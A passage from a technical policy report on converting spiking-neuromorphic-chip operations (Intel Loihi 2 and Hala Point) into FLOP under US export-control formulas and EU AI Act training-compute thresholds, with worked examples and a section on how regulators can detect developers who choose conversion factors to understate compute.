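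The rule is ambiguous for a spiking neuron because N could be the number of connections or the number of spikes that arrived. In the example layer from earlier sections, each of the 1,000 neurons has 1,000 connections and receives about 50 spikes per time step for 20 steps.

| Meaning of N | Operations per update | Total for 20,000 updates | Operations per SynOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections (1,000) | 1,999 | 4 × 10⁷ | 40 |
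| Spikes that arrived (50) | 99 | 2 × 10⁶ | 2 |

The first reading is more natural, since the Bureau counted each adjustable weight in a unit as an input. This reading gives the same total as a dense simulation on a GPU. Another problem is that an exporter could count each weight in addition to the signal it multiplies, which would double N.

Choosing between counting connections and counting spikes made little difference to a speed rating, because the rating assumed that every unit was working at its theoretical maximum, and a chip at its maximum would receive a spike on every connection. The same choice changes a training total by a factor of 20, because real networks rarely spike that much.

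For analog units, exporters simply multiplied the speed by 8, whatever the real precision. IBM's analog HERMES chip, with a peak of 63.1 trillion operations per second, would have scored about 505, roughly a tenth of the limit. Because the multiplier was fixed, nobody had to measure an array's noise, and a manufacturer could not lower a chip's score by making it less accurate. This supports counting analog MACs in full in a training total instead of discounting them by their effective number of bits.

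The rule lasted 13 months. Companies complained that the whole calculation depended on the word "operations", which the Bureau of Industry and Security had not defined and the industry used inconsistently. The Bureau (2023) agreed that the calculation was ambiguous and replaced it, effective 17 November 2023.

### Total Processing Performance

The new measure is Total Processing Performance (TPP), which an exporter calculates as

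TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of MACs per second. The technical notes define a MAC as D = A × B + C, and the factor of 2 follows the convention of counting a MAC as two operations. The bit length is that of the longer input to the multiplication. Exporters add up the results for all the processing units on a chip, and if the chip supports several number formats, they use the format with the highest score.

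Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and about 1,980 trillion at 8 bits, so multiplying its speed by the bit length gives about the same score for both formats.

| Format | Trillion operations per second | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 990 | About 15,800 |
| 8 bits | 1,980 | About 15,800 |

The maker of such a chip cannot change its rating by advertising a different format.

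Under the notes, exporters must also use the speed for dense data when a chip handles both dense and sparse data. Nvidia's specifications for the H100 give 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits "with sparsity", which counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Using that figure would double the score to about 31,700. The 2001 technical note similarly required exporters to ignore unusually short times for operations on values known in advance, such as multiplying by 0 or 1.

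The Bureau of Industry and Security set the main limit at a TPP of 4,800. Chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 can also need a licence if their performance per unit area is high enough, since a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips to equal a restricted one. Chips below 4,800 are exempt if their makers do not design or market them for data centres.

These limits determine which chips are controlled, and separate policies determine how officials treat licence applications. The latest change to those policies appears to be a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). Officials had previously refused licences by default for exports of advanced AI chips to China and Macau. They now consider applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the exporter meets conditions such as independent testing.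 Nvidia's H200 is one chip that qualifies. The rule kept TPP as the measure of performance.

### Rating a Loihi 2 chip

Intel's Hala Point machine has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and two published speeds, 20 petaops for conventional neural networks and 380 trillion 8-bit synapses per second. Dividing each speed by the number of chips gives very different scores per chip.

| What the exporter counts | Speed per chip | TPP |
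|---|---|---|
| 20 petaops, at 8 bits, with each MAC already counted as two operations | 17.4 trillion operations per second | 139 |
| 380 trillion synapses per second, each as one 8-bit MAC | 0.33 trillion MACs per second | 5.3 |
| Binary spikes only, with additions not counted as MACs | 0 | 0 |

Under the technical notes, an exporter should use the highest speed the manufacturer claims, which favours 139, but that speed must be for dense data. The 20 petaops probably include skipped operations, so 5.3 is the better estimate. Both figures are far below 1,600, and the H100's score is over 100 times the higher one.

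The last row depends on whether a synaptic accumulate is a MAC under the notes. A binary spike sets B to 1, which reduces D = A × B + C to D = A + C. This is probably not a MAC, because the formula rates the speed of MAC computation and a circuit that only adds cannot multiply two arbitrary numbers. A lawyer could still argue that it is one, since multiplying by 1 is multiplication.

The argument makes no difference for Loihi 2, because the chip can also send graded spikes, which it multiplies by the weight, and TPP depends on the chip's fastest possible MAC rate, whatever programs its owner runs. The argument matters for a chip like the first Loihi, which could send only binary spikes and would score zero under it. A training total depends instead on the kind of spikes the chip sent in that run.

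The 2023 formula is narrower than the one it replaced. The revised control covers chips with "digital processing units", so a purely analog array seems to fall outside it. When the Bureau made the calculation clearer, it also removed the list that included spiking units, which was its only explicit treatment of the hardware that is hardest to convert.

### Neural computers and neural network chips

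Spiking hardware can need an export licence even if its performance score is close to zero. Entry 4A004 of the control list covers "neural computers" of any speed, alongside optical computers and systolic array computers. The entry was already in the 2001 edition of *Category 4*, when the neighbouring entry set a limit in MTOPS for digital computers. Entry 3A001.a.9 in the electronics chapter also covers neural network integrated circuits without specifying a speed.

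The Bureau of Industry and Security defines neural computers as devices designed or modified to mimic a neuron or a collection of neurons, distinguished by hardware that can "modulate the weights and numbers of the interconnections" based on previous data. This describes on-chip learning, so it fits a chip that runs e-prop or STDP better than one that only runs an already trained network. On a strict reading, the hardware must also be able to change the number of connections, which would exclude chips that only adjust weights.

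Control by type avoids conversion, since an official only has to decide what a device is. But it treats a laboratory chip with a few hundred neurons the same as a machine with a billion. The entry for neural computers has a licence exception for shipments worth up to $5,000, so the value of a shipment partly substitutes for a speed limit. A compute threshold could not rely on device type, because its purpose is to separate large training runs from small ones.

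### What carries over to a training threshold

The formulas rate speed, but each one implies how many floating-point operations a single synaptic operation counts as. The table gives this number, in 16-bit floating-point operations, for adding an 8-bit weight to a 16-bit potential.

| Formula | Implied value of one synaptic operation |
|---|---|
| Composite Theoretical Performance | 1/3 |
| Adjusted Peak Performance | None, since both operations score zero |
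| Bits × TOPS, 2022 | 2 if N is the number of spikes, 40 if it is the number of connections |
| Total Processing Performance | 0 if an addition is not a MAC, 1 if it is |

These formulas have counted the same addition as anything from zero to 40 operations, so a developer who cites one to justify a conversion factor can expect a regulator to cite another. The formulas differ because officials wanted to rank hardware for different uses. APP ignores operations on low-precision numbers because its designers cared about scientific calculation, and TPP counts them because AI chips depend on them.

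Developers might want to borrow bit-length weighting more than any other feature of the export-control formulas, but it transfers worst to training runs. In a chip rating, it keeps one chip from having different scores for different number formats. A training run has already used a particular format, so it doesn't need that adjustment, and the European Commission's equal-precision rule points against a discount for short numbers. The Bureau also left bit length out of its 2025 control on model weights, which covers trained models rather than chips.

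CTP's coefficients for combining processors do not carry over to training totals either. The 300th processor added less than a third of its own speed to the CTP rating, because large clusters work less efficiently. A training total already reflects that inefficiency, since processors slowed by it perform fewer operations, and each operation is the same arithmetic whichever chip performs it.

TPP counts a MAC as two operations, as the Commission's formulas for training compute do. TPP's rule on dense data also suits estimates of training compute from hours and peak speed, because it keeps skipped operations out of the rated speed. Dividing a chip's TPP by the bit length gives the peak speed used in the Commission's hardware-based formula.

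When officials replaced MTOPS with weighted teraFLOPS, they found a machine at the old limit and rated it in the new unit. This may be the most useful precedent for a regulator that wants a threshold in synaptic operations. The regulator could start with a model trained on 10²⁵ FLOP and count the synaptic operations needed to train a spiking model of equal ability. That would base the limit on what a model can do instead of on how much computing an addition takes. It would require a spiking model trained at that scale, and none appears to exist yet.

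## A complete conversion with numbers and its margin of error

Suppose a developer trains a spiking network for 90 days on one Hala Point, Intel's largest Loihi 2 machine, and all the learning takes place on its chips. The run counts as anything from zero to 3 × 10²³ FLOP, depending on the conversion factor.

No developer appears to have trained a model this way, and Intel describes Hala Point as a research prototype. Published attempts at on-chip training are very small. *Bellman Memory Units* (2025) describes an attempt to train Loihi chips to balance a pole on a moving cart. Training stopped after about 25 iterations because the software reserved a separate chip for each new situation, even though each situation took only two neurons, and needed more than the 256 chips available.

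Using a different machine would probably not change the scale of this example. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), the Chinese machine Darwin Monkey has over two billion neurons, nearly twice as many as Hala Point, but it has fewer synapses, about 100 billion compared with Hala Point's 128 billion.

### Totals for the 90-day run

Ninety days is 7.776 × 10⁶ seconds. At Intel's rates of 380 trillion synapses and 240 trillion neuron operations per second, the machine performs

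3.8 × 10¹⁴ × 7.776 × 10⁶ = 2.95 × 10²¹ SynOps

2.4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.776 × 10⁶ = 1.87 × 10²¹ neuron updates

The table converts these totals in seven ways. The last column shows how many machines would have to run for the same 90 days to reach the EU threshold.

| Method | Calculation | FLOP | Machines to reach 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal reading of the AI Act | Integer operations left out | 0 | No number is enough |
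| Energy of an accumulate against a MAC | 2.95 × 10²¹ × 0.9/4.6 | 5.8 × 10²⁰ | About 17,300 |
| One FLOP per SynOp | 2.95 × 10²¹ × 1 | 3.0 × 10²¹ | About 3,400 |
| Two FLOP per SynOp | 2.95 × 10²¹ × 2 | 5.9 × 10²¹ | About 1,700 |
| One per SynOp, three per neuron update | 2.95 × 10²¹ + 3 × 1.87 × 10²¹ | 8.6 × 10²¹ | About 1,200 |
| 20-petaop rate | 2 × 10¹⁶ × 7.776 × 10⁶ | 1.6 × 10²³ | About 64 |
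| 100 FLOP per SynOp | 2.95 × 10²¹ × 100 | 3.0 × 10²³ | About 34 |

The literal FLOP total is zero because networks on Loihi must use fixed-point numbers, with 8-bit weights, according to *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025). Any floating-point training work on the machine's conventional processors would add to that total. The energy-based figure would double to 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP if each MAC counted as two FLOP.

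The total with neuron updates is a ceiling, because a real network would not reach peak speed for both synaptic operations and neuron updates at once. At the worked layer's ratio of 50 SynOps per neuron update, the total would be only about 3.1 × 10²¹. Intel's "neuron operation" could mean a whole update or a single arithmetic step. If it means a single step, the ceiling is 4.8 × 10²¹.

The totals don't count learning separately because Intel gives no rate for weight updates. If the updates use the same circuits as the synaptic operations, 380 trillion per second is their combined limit. If they use separate circuits, the true totals could be higher.

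One machine stays below 10²⁵ FLOP however its operations are counted. Reaching the threshold in the same time would take about 3.9 million Loihi 2 chips at one FLOP per SynOp, or about 1,300 Nvidia H100s running at their 16-bit peak. The conversion factor could still affect the developer's duties, because the two largest totals put a model that generates language above the European Commission's indicative criterion of 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models.

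### The spread against the 30% margin

The largest total is about 500 times the smallest non-zero one. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the reported figure, so a developer who reports 3.0 × 10²¹ FLOP is claiming a true total between 2.1 × 10²¹ and 3.9 × 10²¹. None of the other totals in the table falls in that range. Covering the whole spread of non-zero totals would take about ten such ranges end to end.

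All the rates are peak rates. Running at 30% of peak speed would reduce every total by 70%, but the ratios between the totals would stay the same. Logging spikes reduces the error from utilisation, but not the disagreement about how many FLOP to count per SynOp.

### Settled and arbitrary choices

The law or established practice rules out several of the totals. The table shows which choices that leaves to the developer.

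| Choice | Settled by | Effect on the 90-day total |
|---|---|---|
| Which work counts as training | Law: recital 111 and the Commission's guidelines | Adds any fine-tuning on GPUs and private synthetic data |
| Discount for short numbers | Law: the guidelines count every floating-point precision equally | Weighs against an 8/32 factor, which would give 7.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Operations in a MAC and in an addition | Convention: two and one | One FLOP per binary SynOp, two per graded SynOp |
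| Energy per operation | Convention: ignored in FLOP counts | Rules out 5.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Operations the chip skips | Convention: left out | Probably rules out 1.6 × 10²³ |
| Biological detail the chip does not simulate | Convention: left out | Rules out 3.0 × 10²³ |
| Whether integer operations count toward the EU threshold | The developer | Zero or the full total |
| Whether to count the chip's arithmetic or what a GPU would need for the same network | The developer | 3.0 × 10²¹, or 1.2 × 10²³ if 5% of inputs fire |
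| How to count neuron and weight updates | The developer | 3.0 × 10²¹ to 8.6 × 10²¹ before learning |

The total depends most on whether the count uses the chip's arithmetic or that of a GPU simulating the same network. At 5% firing, a dense GPU simulation of the forward pass takes 40 FLOP for every SynOp on the chip. With 100 machines, the run would total 3.0 × 10²³ FLOP by the chip's arithmetic, less than a thirtieth of the threshold, and 1.2 × 10²⁵ by the GPU's, which is above it. No legal text specifies which method to use.

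Some entries in the table are less firm than others. The equal-precision rule comes from non-binding guidelines. The convention of ignoring energy has an exception in the study by Erben and colleagues, which the EU published in October 2025, three months after the guidelines. Erben and colleagues suggest an energy adjustment for BitNet, a language model design with one-bit weights. An ordinary 16-bit multiplication and addition uses 7.66 picojoules, about 38 times as much as the 0.20 picojoules for BitNet's equivalent. They therefore divide the 6 in the 6 × N × D formula by 38, which gives 0.16 × N × D.

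The same discount would value a SynOp at about 0.05 FLOP and the 90-day run at 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than any non-zero total above. A developer could cite the study for this discount, but the rest of the text gives it little support. In the same passage, Erben and colleagues recommend counting the operations a model actually performs, and their annex counts operations equally at every precision. A one-bit weight still requires an addition, so a count of actual operations would fall by about half at most, not by a factor of 38.

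### Forecasting spikes before a notification is due

A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold. The total FLOP for a conventional model is fairly easy to forecast because it depends on the number of parameters and training tokens, which the developer chooses in advance. The total for a spiking chip also depends on firing rates, which the developer does not choose.

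The European Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is below the threshold, they still have to monitor their actual and expected compute closely. They may have to notify the Commission before training ends, once they can reasonably foresee that the model is likely to cross the threshold.

The developer can bound the spike count in advance. Suppose it plans to run 8,000 Hala Point machines for 90 days. The network and data would need 1.4 × 10²⁶ additions if every input fired at every time step, and a short pilot run shows how often the inputs actually fire. For simplicity, the table counts one FLOP per SynOp and omits neuron and weight updates.

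| Estimate | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Every input fires at every step | 1.4 × 10²⁶ × 100% | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Every machine runs at peak speed | 8,000 × 2.95 × 10²¹ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Highest firing rate in the pilot | 1.4 × 10²⁶ × 10% | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Average firing rate in the pilot | 1.4 × 10²⁶ × 5% | 7.0 × 10²⁴ |

The first two rows are upper limits, and the lower one applies. If it is below 10²⁵, the forward pass cannot cross the threshold whatever the data look like, unless the developer adds machines or time. Here the limit is 2.4 × 10²⁵, so the firing rate decides the outcome. The run crosses the threshold at an average rate of

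10²⁵ / (1.4 × 10²⁶) = 7.1%

The pilot's average firing rate of 5% gives the developer no clear reason to notify before training, but its highest rate is a reason to monitor the FLOP count during the run. If the inputs fire at an average rate of 8% over the first 30 days, the run will have used 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and be on course for 1.1 × 10²⁵. It will stay below the threshold only if the rate averages under 6.7% over the remaining 60 days. Unless the developer has good evidence that the rate will fall that far, such as a similar decline in the pilot, it should treat day 30 as the start of the two-week notification period.

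Pilot runs fit into the usual schedule. Erben and colleagues place scaling experiments, the small runs that test a design before full training, two to six weeks before training starts. They recommend that the developer give notice when it commits its computing resources, in the last two weeks before training. They also want developers to submit minimum and maximum training times. A developer using spiking chips should add a minimum and maximum firing rate. The pilot should include the earliest part of training, when networks often fire most.

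A developer that wants certainty can stop the run when the spike count reaches a preset limit, say 9 × 10²⁴. This is equivalent to limiting the number of training tokens on a GPU, and the developer should record it in the same way.

### Two estimates for a sparse chip

Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report both a hardware-based estimate and a parameter-based one. In the conventional models they compared, the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, but an honest developer's estimates for a spiking chip could easily differ by more than that.

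This example uses a network with 10¹¹ connections and 10⁸ neurons. It processes 10¹¹ tokens on one Hala Point in 90 days, with one time step per token, and each neuron fires in 5% of steps. The learning rule changes a weight once for each spike at either end of its connection, as STDP does. Such a rule would probably not produce a good language model, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Work | Calculation | FLOP on the chip |
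|---|---|---|
| Synaptic operations | 10¹¹ connections × 5% × 10¹¹ steps | 5.0 × 10²⁰ |
| Weight changes | Twice as many, for the two ends | 1.0 × 10²¹ |
| Neuron updates | 10⁸ neurons × 10¹¹ steps × 3 | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Total | | 1.5 × 10²¹ |

The standard parameter-based formula gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹¹, or 6.0 × 10²² FLOP, about 40 times the chip's total. The gap comes from counting inputs that did not fire (a factor of 20) and multiplications that a binary spike does not need (a factor of 2), not from anything the developer did wrong.

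Averaging the two estimates makes matters worse, because they measure different things, and averaging is sensible only when two methods estimate the same quantity with some error. Erben and colleagues recommend a geometric mean in their main text and a harmonic mean in their annex. For this run, these means are 9.5 × 10²¹ and 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, and neither describes any computation that took place.

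For conventional sparse models, Erben and colleagues count only the parameters active in each pass. The developer can adapt the parameter-based estimate in the same way by multiplying the number of connections in each layer by that layer's firing rate, then adding the operations of the chip's own learning rule. This gives about 1.5 × 10²¹. For the hardware-based estimate, the developer multiplies the peak synapse rate by the running time and the share of that time the circuits were busy. If synaptic operations and weight changes use the same circuits, that share is about half, and the result is also about 1.5 × 10²¹.

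The two estimates are a useful check only if they come from separate measurements. If a developer calculates the busy share from the same spike logs that supply the firing rates, the estimates will always agree. The measured time per step, or the power the chips draw, is a better basis for the hardware estimate.

Once the developer has made this correction, any large gap between the estimates needs another explanation. If the hardware-based estimate is higher, the developer may have counted idle time or skipped operations as work, or left some of the machine's training out of the report. If the parameter-based estimate is higher, the developer may have left out some machines or hours, measured firing rates when the network was unusually active, or used software that counts zero weights the chip skips. In conventional training the two estimates rarely differ by more than a factor of 2, and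 that is a reasonable limit here too until there is better evidence from spiking chips.

Erben and colleagues suggest energy use as another check, since regulators can estimate hardware hours from it and providers already have to document their models' energy consumption. But a regulator who used GPU figures would overestimate this run's compute. At its maximum of 2,600 watts, Hala Point uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ joules in 90 days. With that energy, an H100 running at 20 to 60% of its peak speed would perform between 5.7 × 10²¹ and 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, which is 4 to 11 times Hala Point's total, so an honest report would look too low. For a chip that used much less energy per operation than a GPU, the same method would underestimate compute. A regulator therefore needs an energy figure for the specific chip, measured during training.

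### A record of the conversion

The European Commission asks providers who notify it to report the amount of compute in FLOP to two significant figures and describe how they estimated it. For a spiking chip, two significant figures give a false impression of precision unless the provider also reports the conversion factor. The most important figure to record is the count in the chip's own units before conversion, because a regulator who prefers another factor can use it to recalculate the total quickly.

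The table adapts the documentation that Erben and colleagues recommend, with entries for the network above.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Machines and running time | One Hala Point for 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds, and who ran it |
| Network | 10¹¹ connections, 10⁸ neurons, 10¹¹ tokens, one time step per token |
| Number formats and spikes | 8-bit integer weights, binary spikes |
| Firing rates | 5% on average, logged for each layer throughout training |
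| Count before conversion | 5.0 × 10²⁰ SynOps, 10²¹ weight changes, 10¹⁹ neuron updates |
| Floating-point work | FLOP on GPUs and on the machine's conventional processors, or a statement that there was none |
| Conversion factor | One FLOP per SynOp, with the reason and the date of the decision |
| Main total | 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Totals by other methods | 0 on the literal reading, 2.0 × 10²¹ at two FLOP per SynOp, 6.0 × 10²² for the same training on a GPU |
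| Forecast | The limits set before training and every later revision |
| Measurement error | About 10%, mostly from sampling the firing rates |

The developer should report measurement error separately from the choice of factor. In this example, counting one or four operations per neuron update instead of three changes the total by only about 1%, and a 10% error in the firing rates changes it by about 10%. The developer can therefore meet the 30% margin for a given factor. Stating "1.5 × 10²¹, plus or minus 10%" without the totals for the other factors would hide most of the uncertainty.

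### Picking a unit to stay below the threshold

A developer could misuse this freedom by calculating the total in several ways and reporting the lowest. Suppose 8,000 machines run for 90 days at half their peak speed and perform 1.2 × 10²⁵ SynOps. At one FLOP per SynOp, the model is over the threshold. The developer would instead report 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP using the energy ratio, 3.0 × 10²⁴ using a bit-width discount, and zero on the literal reading. Each report could be accurate to within 30% in its own unit.

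A developer could also train a model on GPUs to just below the threshold, finish on integer chips, and apply the literal reading to the second stage. That reading is legally defensible, so the test is whether the developer discloses the operations it left out.

A reviewer can find a hidden factor by dividing the reported FLOP by the number of operations the machines could have performed. Here the machines, running time and busy share imply 1.2 × 10²⁵ SynOps. Dividing the reported 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by that gives about 0.2, the energy ratio of an accumulate to a MAC. A result of 0.25 would suggest an 8/32 discount. The reviewer needs only the hardware figures, which Erben and colleagues consider less sensitive than details of the model's design.

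Other signs of a convenient choice are:

- The developer fixed the factor after it knew the number of spikes.
- The factor differs between training stages, or fell when the developer changed chips.
- The developer reports a small number of FLOP to the Commission but advertises a large number of synaptic operations to customers or investors.
- The report to the Commission omits integer operations that the developer counted for California's law.
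- The model performs much better than other models with the same reported compute.

The last sign, a comparison that Erben and colleagues suggest, is the weakest for a spiking model, because a strong result could mean either that the developer undercounted or that spiking networks learn more from each operation.

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. It can also classify a model as posing systemic risk if its provider fails to make a required notification. The EU's whistleblower rules protect employees who report breaches of the AI Act, and an engineer who had seen the totals from every method would be well placed to report one.

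All of these checks depend on the developer's own records. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing estimates cannot reliably detect falsified data unless the regulator or a trusted third party has access to the hardware. A developer could report any total by altering its spike logs and machine hours to match, and few outsiders have enough experience with these chips to notice.
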